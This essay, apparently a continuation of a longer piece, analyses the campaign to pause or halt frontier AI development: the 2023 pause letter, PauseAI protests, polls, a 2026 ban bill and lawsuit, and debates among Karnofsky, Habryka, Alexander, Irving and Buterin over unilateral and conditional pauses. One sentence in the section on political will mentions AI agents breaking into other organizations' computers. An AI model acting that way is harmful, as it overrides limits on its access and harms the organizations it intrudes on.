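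Nobody knows what a well-funded ten-year campaign could have done. The nearest evidence comes from the much smaller one that began in 2023.

### What the pause movement has changed

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who announced his AI company, xAI, four months later. No lab paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

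The letter had more effect on politicians. In April, 12 members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act published a reply. They thought parts of the letter were too alarmist but shared its main concern, and they asked President Biden and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to call a global summit on AI. Britain held such a summit that November. ChatGPT's popularity might have led to one anyway, but the demand for a halt may have contributed to the summits where labs later made promises to reformers.

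PauseAI's protests have often been very small. According to Transformer, Holly Elmore, who runs its American branch, said this was because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". In 2025 a handful of activists in the Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike instead. One of them, Michael Trazzi, fasted outside Google DeepMind's London offices for a week because he thought a company could easily ignore a one-day protest. He wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop if the other leading labs did. Hassabis said something close to that in an interview at Davos in January 2026, but there is no sign that he was responding to Trazzi. PauseAI's most concrete success is still the parliamentarians' letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

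Polls have shown public support for a pause from the beginning. Soon after the 2023 letter, YouGov found that about 60% of Americans supported a six-month pause. Rethink Priorities told respondents that some experts disagreed with the letter, and found 51% in favor and 25% against. In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, at least until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for that position, but the earlier polls also found more support than opposition.

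These majorities are less useful to abolitionists than they look. The movement can't have created support that existed when it started, and people sacrifice nothing by agreeing with a pollster, though they might if a pause happened. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that stock markets around the world fell the Monday after the heads of four labs endorsed slowing down in September 2026. A poll that asked people how much of their savings they would risk for a pause would be more informative.

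Campaigners have therefore tried to make people care more. Representative Brad Sherman held up Yudkowsky and Soares's bestselling book in Congress in January, according to an anniversary post with the same title as the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026). In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign about extinction and planned cinema showings and outdoor advertising in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) complained that the advertisement neither defined superintelligence nor explained why it would kill anyone. Most people already think human extinction is bad, so an advertisement that only makes them feel this won't change many minds.

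Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put the demand into a bill in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. This more modest abolitionist demand now overlaps with one of the reformers' most ambitious proposals, since Amodei also wants a law to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

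On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings about the danger. The suit is less than a month old and has changed nothing yet. It could do some harm even if it fails, because executives who expect their warnings to be quoted in court have a reason to give fewer of them.

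The movement to halt development hasn't stopped any known training run. Reformers can point to interruptions that lasted weeks, but most of those followed incidents, and reformers had far more people and money. Herd and cousin_it write in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026) that substantial money and effort now go to both approaches, so the next few years may allow a fairer comparison.

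### Karnofsky and Habryka on political will

Holden Karnofsky and Oliver Habryka argued about whether a campaign to halt development would have done better after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. Karnofsky thought governments' reluctance to slow AI down weakened the case for an immediate pause even more than the case for responsible scaling policies (RSPs). He had seen some interest in making labs report large training runs, but almost none in limiting the size of those runs.

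A made-up example shows how he could be right. Suppose there is a 50% chance that politicians are receptive to AI safety. If they are, reform has a 60% chance of working and a halt campaign has a 20% chance. If they aren't, reform has a 20% chance and a halt campaign has a 1% chance. Before anyone tries either, reform has a 40% chance overall and a halt campaign has a 10.5% chance.

After reform fails, the probability that politicians are receptive falls from 50% to 33%. A second attempt at reform then has a 33% chance of success, and a halt campaign has about 7%. The failure cuts reform's chances by about a sixth and the halt's by almost a third, because the halt depends more on receptive politicians.

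A 7% chance of a halt could still be worth more than a 33% chance of reform if a halt would reduce the risk far more. The example also assumes that reform failed because of politicians. If it failed because the labs could rewrite their own rules, its failure is much weaker evidence about a law's prospects.

Habryka answered that he had never expected much support. By early 2026 political will was close to his median forecast from 2023, or perhaps a bit above it, so he saw no reason to lower his opinion of the strategy. He would have supported a short pause in the previous few years mainly because it would have made later pauses more likely, since he didn't think it would have been useful in itself. He thought the best time to halt was when AI reached about the level of capability he expected in early 2027. He also thought people had never properly asked politicians for direct restraint, because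 most of the field's effort had gone into if-then commitments.

Another participant in the discussion argued that political will depends partly on what the labs tell the public. On this view, Amodei had previously made a pause sound not worth considering, and he could have created some political will by calling it possible and desirable.

The lab chiefs' statements in September partly tested that idea, with mixed results. The White House took up the subject within weeks, but Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, pointed out that the accord it produced gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. By November, California had proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, warned people in AI safety not to give up on policy just when fear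 of a catastrophe was highest.

Political will therefore seems to have been easier to increase than Karnofsky's argument implied, although AI agents breaking into other organizations' computers probably did more for it than any campaign. Another obstacle, Olson found, was that few people trusted the labs or the safety advocates who came from inside them. Business leaders also feared that a slowdown would protect the leading labs from cheaper competitors. A movement that had kept its distance from the labs might have been more believable, but it would have had fewer members who could describe from experience what the labs were doing.

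*Plan 1 and Plan 2* suggests that engagement also reduced support for a halt among people who ought to favor it. In this account, some people want their own lab to build superintelligence first for status, and persuade themselves that they would do it most safely. More earnest colleagues then adopt their reluctance to back a global halt. This is guesswork about motives, but it fits the fact that no American frontier lab's chief executive signed the 2025 superintelligence statement. It fits less well with the fact that more than 1,300 lab employees petitioned for help slowing down.

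### Alexander's argument against stopping alone

In the autumn of 2026, much of the debate turned to whether a lab should stop without waiting for others. The blogger Scott Alexander thought too many people in AI safety were demanding this. He called the idea SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", in his post *Against SURA*.

*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alexander's definition of SURA, under which a company that takes the dangers seriously must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it. Its worried employees should quit, including those who work on alignment. A worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects others to keep racing.

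Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he doesn't expect one. He thinks many of the futures in which things go well depend on Plan C, his name for everything else. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarizes how Plan C would work:

1. Safety-minded labs race and widen their lead over the others.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, those labs pause together.
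3. They put all their effort into making one system safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before less careful labs catch up.

If the careful labs stop now, or lose the staff who care about safety, nobody will be left to carry out Plan C. Alexander therefore thinks SURA gives up Plan C for a better chance at Plan A, and he doubts that it improves that chance.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees. He thinks labs reduce risk by doing expensive things, such as delaying a risky project or paying for more monitoring, and that they can afford these only with a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, he argues, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so waiting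 looks much safer to him than to most people in this debate.

Mowshowitz accepts what he considers Alexander's best point, that much of the hope may lie in Plan C. But he thinks Alexander exaggerates the conflict between the plans. An extreme version of SURA could damage Plan C, but he tentatively expects reasonable versions to help it on balance. He also considers it obvious that people who quit major labs and raise the alarm get results.

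Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew attention and may have influenced the timing of Amodei's call for pacing. It is a good argument for some resignations, but a poor one for SURA's demand that every worried employee leave. A lab can easily absorb one departure. If all the worried employees left, each new resignation would attract less notice, and the lab would lose the people most likely to object to a dangerous decision.

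Plan C has its own weakness, because it needs the developer to have a lead over its competitors that it can use up. If CA23 is right that Anthropic's lead will be under a month, the company would have to do in weeks what many researchers expect to take years.

### Irving's conditional pause

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who formerly worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Irving proposes that one frontier lab announce that it has stopped all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. The lab would move the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and would resume training if other labs didn't follow.

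Pausing is easier to justify if a lab can resume when nobody follows. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if every lab pauses, 20% if a careful lab continues and wins the race, and 50% if a careless lab wins. If the careful lab stops for good and the others follow with probability *p*, the risk in percent is 5*p* + 50(1 − *p*), which is below 20 only if *p* is above 67%. If it instead resumes when nobody follows, and the lost time has raised the risk from 20% to 22%, pausing reduces the risk if *p* is above 12%.

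The table gives the lowest probability of others following at which a pause would reduce the risk, and adds a case in which the careful lab is only slightly safer than its rivals:

| | The lab stops for good | The lab resumes if nobody follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk is 20% if the careful lab wins** | 67% | 12% |
| **Risk is 40% if the careful lab wins** | 22% | 5% |

Someone who trusts the careful lab, as Alexander does to some extent, should find the 67% threshold hopeless but might well accept a pause that needs only a 12% chance. But a conditional pause may also be less likely to spread, because rivals that read the announcement and expect the lab to resume can simply wait.

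Irving argues that getting a company to promise a pause if others join is no easier than getting it to pause first. Such a promise obliges the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies seldom do. A company that pauses on its own can define the pause by its own teams and projects, without negotiating a definition with anyone. But pausing first mostly postpones the difficulty, because the company must still judge later whether enough rivals have followed.

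Anthropic's November delay resembles a limited version of this. But the company didn't make resuming depend on what its rivals did, so the delay is a poor test of whether a pause spreads to other labs.

### Whether Plan C is just racing

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself. He compares it with a post by an American technology entrepreneur who openly wanted his own side to dominate AI. Alexander's tone is far more thoughtful, but Buterin thinks both plans amount to the argument that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first.

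He uses one of Alexander's old essays against him. The essay argued for "asymmetric" weapons like logical debate, which work better for people who are right, and against violence and rhetoric, which work equally well for anyone. Any lab that believes it is the careful one can race to build AI. If every such lab follows Plan C, they all speed up, and the plan provides no way to tell which of them was right about itself.

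Alexander replied that he had repeatedly said he preferred a pause by everyone, with a pause among the careful labs as his second choice. He rejects pressing the better side to give up when bargaining fails. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his comparisons. Alexander wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

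Pace offers different analogies. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens starts arming to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterward. A government that stopped the cartels would still arrest the citizens. In another, a company that works on AI safety switches to building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's.

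These analogies differ mainly in what happens if the better side wins. A Ukrainian victory wouldn't endanger the world, but a doomsday device built by nice people might. Alexander's comparisons fit if a careful lab would make superintelligence much safer, and Pace's fit if it would make little difference. The two rows of the table differ on the same point. Nobody has measured this effect, and a careful lab's record on today's models is only indirect evidence of it.

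Some people would oppose even a pause that everyone joined. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on a momentum of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably become a long AI winter. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that if AI is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it. She compares this worry to refusing to let someone put out the fire you are in because you might never get warm again. If investment is that fragile, abolitionists could take some encouragement, since a campaign might slow AI by frightening investors without winning over a government.

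### Pressure from the radical wing

Abolitionists may also have helped reformers get what they wanted. A group with extreme demands or tactics can make moderates look reasonable by comparison, which social scientists call a positive radical flank effect. Transformer gives the example of Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the protests, and the group said its direct action had failed. But the research group Social Change Lab credits it with raising the profile of insulation enough that more moderate groups could win policy changes.

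Experiments suggest that AI abolitionists may not increase support for more moderate safety advocates. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg had people read about factions of the animal rights and climate movements. A radical faction increased support for a moderate one when it used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but a radical agenda alone didn't have this effect. AI abolitionists mostly combine a radical agenda with lawful tactics, and PauseAI forbids its members to break the law.

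More confrontational tactics could backfire. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that an activist from another group, Stop AI, had reportedly made. Both groups condemned violence. The policy researcher Anton Leicht had already warned that a popular movement would risk linking reasonable AI safety organizations with "perceived crackpot protesters".

The AI record contains a few hints of a radical flank effect. Hubinger called his 2023 post *RSPs are pauses done right*, which made sense as a selling point only because other people were demanding a pause. But labs may also have used RSPs to weaken that demand, as Habryka believes. In Congress, the effect was too weak to save Mark Warner's safety bill, which Ted Cruz blocked the same month Sanders and Casar introduced their far more drastic one.

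Better evidence would come from experiments and documents. Researchers could tell a random half of a sample about the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, then ask everyone whether labs should have to host embedded evaluators. They could do the same with legislators' staff, whose opinions matter more. Internal documents could show whether lab executives discussed the threat of a ban before they offered concessions. Amodei's stated reasons for pacing don't include protests or bills, but an executive might not want to admit that pressure worked. If Public Citizen's lawsuit gets far enough, the plaintiffs may obtain internal messages from the weeks before the labs agreed to slow down.
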